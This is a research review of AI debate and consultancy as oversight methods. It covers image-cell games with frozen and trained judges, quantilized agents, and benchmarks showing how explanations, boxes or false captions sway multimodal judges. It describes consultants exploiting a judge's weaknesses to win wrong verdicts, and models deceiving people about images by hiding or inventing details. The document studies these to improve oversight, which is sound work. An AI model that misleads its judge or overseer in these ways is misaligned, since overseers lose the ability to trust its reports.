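In 2026, a post on an online research forum described an improved version of the MNIST game that included consultancy. The researchers divided each image into 36 cells and showed the judge four of them. Only 58,905 combinations of four cells are possible, so a computer could check the judge's response to every one, which allowed the agents to play perfectly. Each agent chose the move that gave it the best result assuming its opponent also played as well as possible, a strategy known as *minimax*.

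The images came from MNIST, FashionMNIST (clothes) and CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles), which each have ten classes. The researchers also made a "whitened" version of each dataset, which removes simple differences between classes, such as which areas tend to be bright. That leaves only more complex patterns to identify the class.

The consultant in this study looks for the class and the four cells that together make the judge most confident, whether or not the class is right. It is not randomly assigned an answer to defend, and it does not give its own best guess. In debate, the first agent commits to a class, and the two agents then take turns choosing cells. The opponent chooses cells that lower the judge's score for that class.

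The judge was a small network trained to classify images from random cells. It was *frozen*, meaning that it stayed the same while the agents learned or searched for ways to persuade it. For consultancy and debate, the table shows selection accuracy, which is how often the first agent proposed the right class.

| Images | Four random cells | Average over all choices of cells | Consultancy | Debate, four turns | Classifier with the whole image |
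|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60.6% | 93.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% | 99.2% |
| MNIST, whitened | 58.0% | 94.7% | 72.0% | 93.3% | 99.7% |
| FashionMNIST | 66.7% | 79.4% | 72.6% | 79.6% | 90.5% |
| FashionMNIST, whitened | 55.6% | 72.5% | 50.6% | 73.6% | 97.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 39.3% | 49.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% | 70.9% |
| CIFAR-10, whitened | 31.0% | 44.4% | 31.5% | 40.3% | 69.6% |

Debate beat consultancy on all six datasets, by 4.8 to 22.9 points. But it did about as well as a method that involves no persuasion, which runs the judge on every possible choice of four cells, averages the scores and picks the class with the highest average. On MNIST, the judge picks the right digit only 60.6% of the time from one random choice of cells, but different choices lead to different mistakes, which mostly cancel out. A few hundred choices are enough. In a related run on whitened FashionMNIST, averaging over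 256 random choices gave 64.4%, and using all 58,905 gave 64.6%.

In principle, four cells are enough for almost perfect accuracy. When the researchers searched for the four cells that made the judge most confident of the class chosen by the full-image classifier, the judge's accuracy was within 2.3 points of that classifier's on every dataset. This suggests why the judge is easy to fool, since an agent that can find four cells to support the correct class can often do the same for a wrong one.

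### What happens as the agents get stronger

The researchers varied the agents' strength by using *quantilizers*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016 as a safer alternative to agents that always pick the highest-scoring action. A quantilizer starts from a distribution of actions that somebody considers reasonably safe, such as the actions a person might take. It keeps the best-scoring fraction $q$ and picks from it at random. If a harmful action has probability $p$ in the original distribution, the quantilizer picks it with probability at most $p/q$.

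If one in 10,000 choices of cells would badly mislead the judge, a consultant that always picks the best option might show the judge such cells every time, while one that picks at random from its best 1% would show them at most 1% of the time.

In the image game, the quantilized consultant works out, for each class $c$, the $k$ choices of cells that make the judge most confident of that class. Call this set $T_k(c)$. The consultant then commits to the class with the highest average confidence,

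$$\hat{c} = \arg\max_c \frac{1}{k} \sum_{m \in T_k(c)} J(c \mid x_m),$$

where $J(c \mid x_m)$ is the probability that the judge gives to class $c$ when it sees the cells $m$. Finally, it shows the judge one of the $k$ choices at random. With $k = 1$, this is the perfect consultant. With $k = 58{,}905$, it is the averaging method.

From the consultant's weakest setting to its strongest, its selection accuracy fell on every dataset, by between 3.1 and 22.8 points. Debate changed much less. At the strongest setting, debate scored between 4.0 points below the averaging method and 1.8 points above it.

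Under consultancy, the judge's own accuracy instead rose at first on five of the six datasets, as the consultant learned to pick informative cells. It then fell as the consultant began to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

The researchers think debate acts mainly as a *regulariser*, keeping an optimiser away from extreme solutions, and don't take its lead over consultancy as evidence that the judge learned much from the exchange. The consultant misleads the judge by finding rare combinations of cells that make the judge confident of a wrong class. In a debate, the opponent chooses half of the cells and can break up those combinations. Choosing cells at random also avoids them, which would explain why averaging does about as well as debate.

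Two other results support this reading. With each method at its best strength, debate's lead in selection accuracy shrank to between 0.4 and 2.9 points, and consultancy had higher judge accuracy on four of the six datasets. Debate also improved the first agent's claims more than the judge's understanding. On whitened MNIST, the first agent's class was right 93.3% of the time after a full-strength debate with four turns, but the judge's own best guess from the same cells was right only 75.8%.

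Even so, a regulariser would be useful, because consultancy did best when the consultant searched weakly or not at all, and an overseer usually can't limit how hard a capable model searches. Debate kept most of its accuracy without anyone having to choose the right search setting.

A more serious limit is that averaging works only if random evidence tends to favour the truth. Four random patches of a handwritten 7 often look like part of a 7, but if the question is about a mug in a kitchen photograph, four random patches will probably miss it. Similarly, the researchers note that random lines from a book are unlikely to answer a specific question. In a CLEVR scene, the colours of the other objects carry no information about the colour of the sphere. An opponent who points to the sphere would therefore help the judge much more than random cells would, so these results may understate how much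 debate can help on such scenes.

### Training the judge to expect persuasion

A frozen judge treats the four cells as a random sample, although the agents chose them to persuade it. The researchers therefore also trained judges on the games. At each step, the agents played as well as they could against the current judge, and the researchers then updated the judge to give the true class a higher score on the cells it had just seen. To save time, the agents considered only 1,296 options per image, 2.2% of those available to the consultant.

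Each debate judge also had a *shuffled control*, a judge trained on debates in which it saw the four cells but not which agent had revealed each one. If the debate judge does better than the control, it is probably using the fact that the two agents have opposite aims.

On MNIST, this knowledge helped when the judge couldn't see which class the first agent had claimed. With an opponent that only criticised, the judge was right 85.2% of the time after four turns, compared with 73.7% for the control. After two turns, in which each agent revealed two cells at once, it was right 92.3% of the time, compared with 87.0% for the control. But the judge trained on consultancy scored higher, at 95.8%.

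When the judge could see the claimed class, the advantage over the controls almost disappeared:

| Judge accuracy with the claim visible | MNIST | FashionMNIST, whitened |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 94.4% | 75.5% |
| Debate, two turns | 93.3–94.1% | 75.3–76.1% |
| Shuffled control, two turns | 93.3–94.1% | 74.3–75.9% |
| Debate, four turns | 88.3–88.9% | 65.5–67.5% |
| Shuffled control, four turns | 87.6–88.1% | 66.0–67.9% |

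The ranges cover three different rules for the opponent. The best debate result on whitened FashionMNIST is only 0.6 points above consultancy. With test sets of 10,000 images, that difference could easily be due to chance. A small lead for debate in a separate CIFAR-10 run wasn't statistically significant either.

These judges mostly learned to accept the first agent's claim. This was a reasonable policy because they had also learned to give low scores to claims that contradicted the cells, so an agent usually scored highest by claiming the true class.

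Against the frozen judge, a stronger search made the consultant's claims less accurate, but training the judge may have reversed this effect. On whitened FashionMNIST, the trained judge was right 73.5% of the time when the consultant searched 324 options and 76.6% when it searched 1,296. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy rose from 45.0% to 47.0% when the search grew from 144 options to 1,296. Nobody knows whether the trained judges would remain accurate against a consultant that searched all 58,905 options.

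The researchers had no clear explanation of why four turns were worse than two. The limited search may be the cause, because an agent in the four-turn version considered only six cells at each move. With exact search against the frozen judge, four turns did about as well as two.

Two scoring rules also spoiled the debate. Under one, the opponent named its class right after the first agent and won if that class scored higher. If the first agent's class was strong, the opponent's best choice was to name the same one. Neither agent then had any reason to reveal useful cells, and the accuracy of a judge who couldn't see the claims fell to about 58%, no better than with random cells. Letting the opponent name its class only after all the cells were visible prevented this.

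In the second failure, the researchers trained judges to say whether the first agent's claim was right, rather than to name the class. The agents' claims became no more accurate than guesses in ten of thirteen versions, although the judges kept improving at their task. A judge can do well at that task by rejecting nearly everything, which leaves the agent little incentive to make true claims.

In a further test, the agents could argue in a minimal way by attaching a signal of 0 or 1 to every cell they revealed. The signals made almost no difference to accuracy. The agents mostly used them to repeat the claimed class, which the judge already knew. Arguments in words could do much more, because debaters can describe parts of the image that the judge hasn't seen.

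Irving and colleagues kept their judge fixed because, they argued, training it alongside the agents assumes knowledge of the truth, which debate is supposed to do without. The forum researchers reply that the theory of debate assumes a judge limited only by computing power, so a judge who can be tricked with odd cells doesn't test that theory. Both kinds of test are useful, since a frozen judge shows what happens to an unprepared overseer, and a trained judge shows how much of debate's advantage remains once the overseer knows that others have chosen the evidence. Training is also more realistic for a hidden picture than for a superhuman task, because people can look at practice pictures and supply the answers.

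The judges were small networks that sorted simple images into ten classes, so the results are weak evidence of how a large language model would judge a debate. The agents could also test every option on the judge, which a debater facing a human judge can't do.

### Pointing at the evidence

Debaters can also support a claim by pointing to the relevant part of the picture. *Debate with Images* (ICML 2026) applies this idea to deception. Its benchmark, MM-DeceptionBench, consists of situations in which a model may mislead people about an image it has understood correctly, for example by hiding an important detail, exaggerating what it can see or inventing something that isn't there. Several models argue opposing sides of the same case and have to support their claims with specific evidence from the image. The paper concludes that this helps to expose misleading answers that a single AI judge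 may miss.

This kind of deception makes the choice of evidence more important. A model that hides a warning label won't point to it, but an opponent with the same picture can. If the judge can see the region the opponent marks, it can check for the label itself.

A text-only judge gets less from a mark, because a rectangle without its contents doesn't show whether the label exists. But the mark does tie the claim to a place, so a debater who has said that the red mug is inside a particular rectangle can't later claim to have meant a different mug. The MNIST results suggest that such commitments can be valuable, but only if the judge eventually gets trustworthy evidence from that place.

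### How much of a source does a text judge need?

The amount of evidence is easier to vary with text, because an experimenter can add or remove sentences without changing anything else. Kumar and colleagues did this with RAGTruth, a collection of answers that language models wrote from retrieved passages. People have marked the errors in these answers.

| What the judge saw | Marked errors found | False alarms per error-free answer |
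|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 60.7% | 12.4 |
| The answer and passages from a different item | 76.1% | 20.9 |
| The answer and the right passages | 92.3% | 7.5 |

When shown the wrong passages, the judge found more errors only because it objected to far more of the text, both correct and incorrect. If the same holds for images, a genuine crop from the wrong place may be worse than no crop.

Which sentences the judge saw mattered much more than how many it saw. In another test, the judge received only the three source sentences nearest to each claim, 11% of the source overall. It found 90.8% of the errors, compared with 92.7% with the whole source. False alarms rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer, so the result missed a target set in advance. When the judge received everything except those sentences, false alarms nearly tripled.

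A stronger judge didn't make up for missing material. Three judges, whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17, checked a set of 1,100 claims. They scored between 56.5% and 58.7% without the source document and between 77.5% and 79.5% with it. Guessing would score 50%.

Partial access also helped when a model revised its work in response to the judge's complaints. The task was to follow instructions with several requirements, such as a length limit. When the judge saw none of the requirements, the revisions met fewer of them than the original answers did, a net loss of 12.0 points. The revisions gained 4.2 points when the judge saw 63% of the requirements and 4.8 points when it saw all of them.

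On a set of news summaries, the judge's score fell from 76.9% with the original article alone to 61.8% when it also received a correct summary written by a person. It often flagged sentences that were true to the article but missing from that summary. A trusted caption might cause the same problem for a judge of image descriptions. If the caption doesn't mention a mug in the image, the judge may reject a true statement about the mug.

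In the test with 11% of the source, a neutral program chose the evidence, and every sentence was genuine. A program can find the sentences most similar to a claim by comparing text. But it has to recognise objects to find the right part of a photograph, and it could make mistakes in doing so.

### Separating the amount, the choice and the guarantee

A study on CLEVR-type scenes could use a *factorial design*, independently varying the amount of evidence, who selects it and whether it is verified. A text-only judge could take part because the evidence would be facts from the scene graph, such as "the blue sphere is rubber".

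In every condition, the judge would first read the same two opening statements, one for each answer. It would then receive two or four facts, which would be picked at random, by one speaker, or by both speakers in turn. In the verified conditions, software would look up the facts. In the unverified ones, a speaker would state them, truthfully or not, and a coin flip would decide which speaker if the facts were picked at random. This makes twelve conditions. Two more would provide the blind baseline, with no facts or statements, and the sighted ceiling, with the full scene graph.

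In the debate about the scene with five objects, the speakers disagree only about the blue sphere's material. Each object has four attributes, so there are 20 facts about the scene, and only one settles the dispute. Suppose the speakers are equally persuasive, each picks the facts most helpful to its side, and the judge guesses unless software gives it the decisive fact.

| Who picks the facts | Two verified facts | Four verified facts | Unverified facts |
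|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 55% | 60% | 50% |
| One speaker, honest half the time | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| Both speakers | 100% | 100% | 50% |

When there is only one speaker, an honest speaker reveals the sphere's material and a liar reveals something else, so the judge has to guess in half of the cases. But a trained judge could learn that a speaker who avoids the disputed fact is probably lying. Its accuracy would then rise from 75% to 100%, and having two speakers pick facts would no longer help. Similarly, in the image-cell games, debate beat consultancy with a frozen judge but not with a trained one. Experimenters should therefore run the design with both a frozen judge and a judge trained on a separate set of scenes.

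Real results will be less tidy. Some disputes are about whether an object exists, so speakers should also be able to ask for facts such as "there is nothing else left of the green sphere". A shuffled control, in which the judge doesn't know who asked for each fact, would show whether the judge uses this knowledge.

With 1,000 scenes, each used in all fourteen conditions, the study would need 14,000 verdicts. The margin of error for one condition would be about three percentage points. To test whether a second speaker helps more when the facts are verified, experimenters would compare four groups of 2,000 verdicts. The margin of error for that comparison would be at most about 4.4 points if the verdicts are independent.

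Kumar and colleagues used a similar design with four factors: the question, the source, a list of requirements and the type of judge. They summarised each factor by its *Shapley value*, the average of what it adds across every possible order of introducing the factors. For a language-model judge, the source accounted for all of the improvement in finding errors, while the list of requirements reduced false alarms the most.

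Averages like these can hide how much the benefit of verification depends on how the facts are picked. In the predictions for two facts, verification adds 5 points if the facts are picked at random and 50 if both speakers pick them. The average, 27.5, describes neither case, so a study should report every condition separately.

The design could also use photographs, with software cropping the original file, but a text-only judge would still depend on a model's description of each crop.

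## Does a judge that is given the whole image use it?

The sighted ceiling is a fair reference only if the sighted judge uses the image. That judge often reads the same debate or explanation as the blind one, and if it mostly follows the text, the two will reach nearly the same verdicts. Comparing them will then greatly understate how much the missing image reduces the blind judge's accuracy.

A judge that is given the whole image may still rely on text. Many audio models do this, which makes them poor comparison judges. Khanbayov and Kurban cite a finding by Zou and colleagues that giving judges the image raised their accuracy by less than 5% on VL-RewardBench, a set of paired replies to questions about pictures.

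### Changing only the explanation

In their JUPE benchmark, Cai and colleagues kept the picture, question and answer the same and varied only the explanation. For the main test, GPT-5.4 mini answered 180 questions about medical images, charts, and pictures that often lead models to describe things that aren't there. It got 84 right and 96 wrong. Fourteen judges given the picture then rated each answer as definitely correct, probably correct, probably incorrect or definitely incorrect.

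The judges saw each answer alone and with several kinds of explanation. One was the step-by-step reasoning that GPT-5.4 mini had produced with the answer. Another was a plain justification written afterwards. A third was a rewrite that used one of 41 persuasion techniques, such as compliments or threats. As controls, the researchers used filler that could accompany any answer and reasoning taken from a different question.

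| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Persuasive rewrite | 29.9% | 12.6% |
| Generic filler | 45.5% | 25.1% |
| Reasoning from another question | 74.5% | 54.0% |

When judges saw any of the three plausible explanations, their rejection rate for wrong answers fell by 12.5 to 13.8 percentage points. Their rejection rate for right answers also fell, by about 11 points, so overall accuracy fell only slightly, from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%. Persuasion techniques were no more effective on average than a plain justification.

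Judges sometimes reversed even confident verdicts. After calling a wrong answer "definitely incorrect", a judge accepted the same answer 36–39% of the time when it came with a plausible explanation, and 10% of the time when it came with generic filler.

In signal detection terms, the judges' criterion shifted towards acceptance by 0.39 to 0.45, while their discriminability showed no clear change. Discriminability started low, at about 0.54 based on the average rejection rates. The 95% range for its change with a plain justification was −0.16 to +0.26, so the study can't rule out a moderate loss or gain.

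The plausible explanations therefore made the judges more lenient, rather than making them ignore the picture. In consultancy, a lenient judge lets more errors through. In a debate, leniency towards both sides should largely cancel out, because the judge has to pick one. Low discriminability would still be a problem, because in the standard signal detection model, an unbiased judge with a discriminability of 0.54 would pick the right side of a two-answer dispute only about 65% of the time. JUPE has no debates, so it does not test these predictions.

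The controls show that the content of the explanation matters. Generic filler made the judges slightly stricter, so the presence of text alone doesn't explain their leniency. Reasoning from another question made all 14 judges stricter, and on average they rejected more than half of the right answers. The judges' only task was to decide whether the answer was correct given the picture, so a bad explanation should not have counted against a right answer.

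Plausible explanations did not make two of the judges more lenient on the main set. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected slightly more wrong answers when given either an explanation or filler, and the two had about the same effect. GPT-5.6 Luna became better at telling right answers from wrong ones with explanations, but also with filler. On a separate set of 120 questions about GQA photographs, explanations lowered Luna's rejection of wrong answers from 75.0% to about 70%. The eight open models were affected most, and their rejection of wrong answers fell by an average of about 20 points on the main set.

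Checking that the judge can answer the questions by itself doesn't rule out this problem. On 70 easy questions, the judges answered 93.2% correctly without help, but they rejected 84% of deliberately wrong answers, and 77% when those answers came with persuasive explanations.

Cai and colleagues ran the commercial judges at their lowest reasoning settings, so these models might do better with more reasoning. Results from six open models suggest only a modest improvement. When these models reasoned before giving a verdict, explanations raised their ratings of wrong answers by 10 to 12 points out of 100, compared with about 14 without reasoning.

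### Removing or damaging the picture

Cai and colleagues also gave 11 judges a blank image in place of the picture. Their average rejection rates make it possible to estimate how accurate the judges would be if half of the answers were right:

| Explanation | Real picture | Blank picture | Gain from the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.4% | 52.8% | 5.6 points |
| Plain justification | 56.5% | 53.8% | 2.7 points |
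| Step-by-step reasoning | 57.0% | 54.2% | 2.8 points |
| Persuasive rewrite | 56.8% | 53.9% | 2.9 points |

By this estimate, a plausible explanation halves the gain from seeing the picture. An experimenter who measured the ceiling with explanations present would therefore underestimate how much hiding the picture lowers a judge's performance. All of these gains are small, though, and the difference between them has no published margin of error. Most judges used the picture to some extent, since discriminability was lower with the blank image in 40 of 44 combinations of judge and explanation.

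The average doesn't show that at least one judge, InternVL3.5-8B, would be useless as a ceiling. When it read a plain justification with the real image, it rejected 10.4% of wrong answers and 4.8% of right ones. With a blank image, it rejected 11.5% of wrong answers and 4.8% of right ones.

Damaging the picture was less informative than removing it. The researchers tested nine judges on pictures degraded by heavy JPEG compression or random noise. Explanations lowered the judges' rejection of wrong answers by 18–19 points, compared with about 16 for the same judges on clean pictures. But without explanations, the judges told right answers from wrong ones about as well as they did on clean pictures, so the damage probably left the details they needed intact.

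Pointing to something in the picture can also make a judge more lenient. On the GQA questions, the judges rejected 73.0% of wrong answers when given no explanation and 57.5% when given a plain justification. When the justification came with a red box around the object that the answer named, they rejected 50.3%. The box accurately showed where the object was, but not whether it answered the question. A debater who points to a real object in support of a false answer might mislead a sighted judge in the same way.

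### Instructions that were meant to help

The simplest remedy is to add a sentence to the judge's instructions. Cai and colleagues tried five such sentences on ten judges that read persuasive explanations. These judges rejected 40.2% of wrong answers without an explanation and 24.4% with one. Telling them to be conservative about accepting answers raised the lower rate to 30.4%, and telling them to work out their own answer first raised it to 27.5%. Warning them that the explanation might be biased or persuasive changed the rate by less than one percentage point, as did asking them to summarise the explanation.

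Two Gemma models account for about three quarters of the gain from the conservative instruction, but they also rejected more right answers. Gemma 3-12B, for example, rejected 24.8% of right answers with the instruction, up from 9.8%. The instruction to answer first may have done little because the judges could output only a single letter, so they could not write down their own answer before giving a verdict.

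### Changing only the picture

Khanbayov and Kurban's audit, GroundJudge, instead keeps the text fixed and edits the picture so that the correct verdict flips. Suppose a bar in a chart reaches 42, and the judge is given reasoning in which the bar reaches 38. The judge should reject the reasoning. Software then redraws the bar at 38, which makes the same reasoning correct, and the judge should now accept it.

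The *Verdict Grounding Score*, or VGS, is the share of verdicts that change after such an edit, minus the share that change when the picture is merely saved again in a way that leaves its content intact:

$$\text{VGS} = \Pr(\text{verdict changes after the edit}) - \Pr(\text{verdict changes after re-saving}).$$

A judge that ignores the picture scores 0, and one that always follows it scores 1. A judge that is always wrong would also score 1, because its verdict would change with every edit. The score therefore measures whether a judge uses the picture, not whether its verdicts are correct.

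The second score, the *grounded-error detection rate* (GEDR), uses only the original picture. The judge rates two versions of the reasoning, one with the true value, 42, and one with a false value, 38. GEDR is how often it rates the true version higher. If both versions are equally plausible as text, a judge that can't see the picture will do this at most half the time, and less often if it gives many ties.

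### Why a low score can be a false alarm

A judge may get a low VGS because it ignores the picture, or because it looks at the picture but misses the edit. In the chart example, the judge reads 42 from the original bar and 38 in the text, so it rejects the reasoning. The edit lowers the bar to 38. If the judge still reads the bar as 42, it rejects the reasoning again.

So the verdict can change only if the judge's reading changes. A judge gets the same low VGS whether it never looked at the chart, looked but failed to perceive the edit, or perceived the edit but then relied on what it expected the chart to show.

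GEDR helps because it doesn't require the judge to notice an edit. Let $\pi_1$ be the share of original pictures that the judge reads correctly, $\pi_2$ the share of edited pictures that it reads correctly, and $\Delta$ the share of verdicts that change after re-saving. Under Khanbayov and Kurban's assumptions, $\text{GEDR}=\pi_1$ and $\text{VGS}=\pi_2-\Delta$, which gives

$$\pi_1-\pi_2=\text{GEDR}-\text{VGS}-\Delta.$$

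For a hypothetical judge with a GEDR of 0.80, a VGS of 0.45 and a $\Delta$ of 0.05, the difference is 0.30. The judge reads 80% of the original pictures correctly but only 50% of the edited ones.

The formula assumes that when a judge misreads the original picture, it never gets exactly the false value in the text. This is reasonable for numbers on a chart, but it fails for yes/no questions, because a judge that misreads a "yes" must get "no". Two of the four datasets in the audit, HallusionBench and MathVista, have yes/no answers.

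### Results for nine judges

| Judge | Average VGS | Average GEDR |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| VisualPRM-8B | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.21 | 0.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | −0.01 | 0.48 |

These averages give each dataset equal weight, so the 38 items from MathVista and ScienceQA count as much as the 204 from ChartQA (100) and HallusionBench (104).

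On the two larger datasets, every judge had a higher GEDR than VGS, by 0.32 on average. The formula implies that the typical judge could read the edited picture only about half as often as the original. But only ChartQA, of these two datasets, fits the formula's assumptions, because HallusionBench uses yes/no questions. Khanbayov and Kurban derived the formula after seeing this pattern, so they predicted the result for a tenth judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, before testing it. As predicted, its GEDR was higher than its VGS on all four datasets.

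Rejecting every judge with a VGS below 0.20 would have been a mistake in six of the 36 combinations of judge and dataset, by the researchers' count. In those six, GEDR was above 0.5, which suggests that the judge was using the picture. The clearest case is Llama 3.2 Vision, which detected every false claim on ScienceQA but had a VGS of zero. Llama probably did notice when the picture was edited, because its average score fell from 8.2 to 6.5, but its scores rarely crossed the cut-off between accepting and rejecting.

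Khanbayov and Kurban also varied the size of the edits to the bars for four judges. Three responded no more strongly to larger edits, and the fourth showed a statistically significant but tiny increase. This casts doubt on the idea that judges mainly overlook small changes, because larger ones should have been easier to notice. The judges may have perceived many of the edits and still kept to the text.

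The audit also shows that a test meant to require sight can easily end up testing general knowledge. The ScienceQA items show a map with one state highlighted and ask for its capital. In the first version, the text named the state, so a judge without the map could spot a wrong capital. Judges without the map still caught nearly all the errors after the name was removed, because the false capital was usually not among the four answer options. Fixing this reduced the set from 48 items to 22. One judge without the map still had a GEDR of 0.64, although with so few items that could be chance.

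The four commercial judges changed their verdicts in 77% of cases when the picture was blank but in only 57% when it came from a different question, so they apparently reacted more to a missing picture than to a wrong one. Counting changed verdicts with a blank picture can therefore overstate how much a judge uses the picture. A better test, used in JUPE, is to compare how well the judge tells right answers from wrong ones with and without the picture.

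### False text beside the picture

In *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, Lai and Huang (2026) tested whether a misleading sentence changes what a model reports about a picture. They use the term *contextual sycophancy* for a model following the text against the evidence of the image. Their 998 cases consist of 499 strange computer-generated scenes and 499 ordinary photographs. For the strange scenes, the false sentence described what a viewer would normally expect to see.

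In their staged method, the model first describes the picture without seeing the sentence. A second call to the model then combines the description with the sentence and answers the question. The table shows accuracy on the strange scenes:

| Model | Picture only | Picture and false sentence | Description first, then false sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 26.3% | 7.9% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.3% | 66.7% | 86.4% |
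| Qwen3-VL Thinking | 35.7% | 41.7% | 80.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.6% | 52.3% | 79.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.1% | 49.3% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3-VL Instruct | 56.2% | 77.8% | 68.0% |

GPT-5.1 repeated the false claim in 92% of cases. The other five models did better with the false sentence than with the picture alone, possibly because the sentence showed them which detail matters. For example, if a kettle is full of sand and the caption mentions water, the model may look more closely at the kettle's contents. The prompt for the combined test also told models to prioritize the picture, which may explain part of the improvement.

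The source of the text also mattered. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the original sentences. On 100 strange scenes with new false sentences by GPT-4o, GPT-5.1 scored 68.0% when it saw the picture and sentence together. A model that isn't misled by one writer's false text may therefore be misled by another's, so a ceiling judge needs testing on the kind of text the study's debaters will write.

Describing the picture first helped five of the six models with the original sentences. Much of the gain came from using two steps. GPT-5.1 scored 63.7% with two steps even when it saw the false sentence from the start, and 84.2% when the first step hid the sentence. Kimi K2.5 did better when it saw the sentence from the start. With GPT-4o's sentences, three of the four models tested did worse with the staged method than when they saw everything at once.

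### What the three designs can show

| Study | What stays the same | What changes | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | Picture, question and answer | The explanation | Whether text changes a verdict |
| Khanbayov and Kurban | The reasoning text | The picture | Whether a verdict follows the picture |
| Lai and Huang | Picture and question | A sentence, and when the model sees it | Whether text changes the model's own answer |

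A judge could do well in one of these tests and badly in another. The reasoning in GroundJudge isn't written to persuade anyone, so a judge with a high VGS might still give in to a skilled debater. A judge that becomes more lenient in JUPE may still use the picture to tell right answers from wrong ones. Lai and Huang's models answered questions themselves, and a model that resists a false caption may not be as good at judging another model's answer. None of the three studies used debates, so experimenters need to test the ceiling judge under their own study's conditions.

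### Checking the ceiling judge

A scene generator makes this test easy. In the earlier debate about whether the blue sphere was rubber or metal, the experimenter can change the sphere to metal, render the scene again, and show the judge the new picture with the same debate. The correct answer changes from 1 to 2, so a judge who uses the picture should switch sides.

Over many such pairs of pictures, a judge that follows only the debate will score 50%. Results by pair are more informative than overall accuracy. A judge that follows the picture in 60% of pairs and the debate in the other 40% would score 80% overall, which might be mistaken for a reasonable ceiling. With 200 pairs, the margin of error for the 60% would be about seven percentage points.

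If the judge doesn't switch, the experimenter can show it each picture without the debate and ask what the sphere is made of. If it answers correctly both times, the debate probably overrode what it saw. If it names the same material twice, it can't see the difference, and a larger picture or a better vision model may help. The experimenter should also render the original scene again with slightly different lighting, to measure how often the verdict changes when the material hasn't.

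Edits to photographs are much less reliable. Khanbayov and Kurban tried to recolour objects in GQA photographs, but they dropped the dataset because, after seven rounds of improvements, people judged only 70% of the edits valid, short of the required 95%. In 16 of the 30 failures, the new colour wasn't noticeable. An easier test for photographs is to swap in a picture from another question and check that the judge's accuracy falls to about the level of a blind judge who reads the same debate.

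The study should also measure the ceiling twice, once with the picture alone and once with the picture and the debate. Debaters cannot influence the first score, so a lower second score would mean that the debate misled the sighted judge. If a text-only judge gets the scene graph instead of a picture, the experimenter should run the same checks, changing "rubber" to "metal" in the scene graph and leaving the debate unchanged.

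## Do findings from synthetic scenes hold for natural images?

Suppose a study on CLEVR scenes finds that a text-only judge is right 70% of the time after a debate and 58% of the time after consultancy. It also finds that the judge tends to believe confident lies about colour and does better when shown some verified facts. The absolute accuracy, the ranking of methods, the kind of error and the effect of more access can each carry over to photographs even if the others do not.

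The numbers in this table are invented:

| Method | CLEVR-style scenes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 50% | 62% |
| Consultancy | 58% | 66% |
| Debate | 70% | 71% |
| Debate with two verified facts | 92% | 78% |

The four methods rank in the same order in both columns, so a researcher who picked the best one from the synthetic results would also pick correctly for photographs. But a researcher who relied on the 92% from the synthetic scenes would expect 8 wrong verdicts in every 100 photographs and get 22. Verified facts raise debate's accuracy by 22 points on the synthetic scenes but only 7 on the photographs, a difference that could decide whether they are worth paying someone to verify.

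Accuracy figures also don't show what kind of errors this judge makes. It might err on the synthetic scenes mostly by believing lies about colour, and on the photographs mostly by rejecting true reports that sound unlikely, such as a report of a green banana.

### The case for transfer

Hiding a picture from the judge has the same basic effect whether the picture is a synthetic scene or a natural image. The judge has only the debaters' word for the material of a sphere or the colour of a mug, and in both cases the data-processing inequality limits what the judge can learn about the picture. Simple scenes let an experimenter study this effect without also having to ask whether the debaters recognised an unusual object.

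Exact labels also make a real difference between two methods easier to find on synthetic scenes, because errors in an answer key shrink the measured difference.

Logical contradictions don't depend on how an image looks. Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj describe a consistency check from GQA, the dataset of photographs with scene graphs. A model that places an apple to the left of a plate should also place the plate to the right of the apple. A judge can apply the same check to a cube and a sphere in a synthetic scene, and doesn't need to see the image in either case.

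### The case against

Johnson and colleagues warned that "accuracy on CLEVR is not an end goal in itself". A program written by hand for CLEVR's few shapes and colours might score well there and be useless elsewhere, so they recommended using CLEVR together with other datasets.

The small vocabulary also limits how debaters can lie. They can misstate a CLEVR object's size, colour, material, shape or position, but little else. In a photo of a kitchen, they could invent steam, a chipped handle or a reflection in the window. These extra details give a dishonest debater more ways to mislead, but they also give an honest opponent more to challenge, so it's hard to predict which side benefits.

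Background knowledge is a bigger difference. It is useless for CLEVR's random scenes, but with photographs it raises the blind baseline and can help the judge spot an implausible lie, such as a claim that the kettle is on the floor. It also makes the judge suspicious of true reports about unusual scenes. Which effect is larger depends on how often the pictures are unusual. Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj illustrate how much that can matter with the benchmark VQA-CP, which rearranges the photographs and questions of an older benchmark so that answers common in training become rare in testing. The best models of 2018 lost more than 20 points, although the pictures looked the same as before.

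CLEVR also has little ambiguity, because its colours are distinct and its generator keeps objects apart. Two honest debaters can disagree about whether a mug in a photograph is red or orange. A judge who has learned from CLEVR debates that disagreement means somebody is lying or mistaken would wrongly conclude the same about them.

Finally, models have probably trained on many scenes like CLEVR's, so they may describe these scenes more accurately than a photograph of a cluttered room. A judge who trusts their descriptions of synthetic scenes might then trust their descriptions of photographs too much.

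These objections are strongest against assuming that a method will be as accurate on natural images as on synthetic scenes. They are weaker against assuming that methods will rank in the same order, since two methods can both lose accuracy and keep their order. The same objections also mean that debate might help a judge with photographs even if it doesn't help with CLEVR scenes, because the judge can test some claims about a photograph against everyday knowledge, such as what kitchens usually contain.

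### The closest paired comparison

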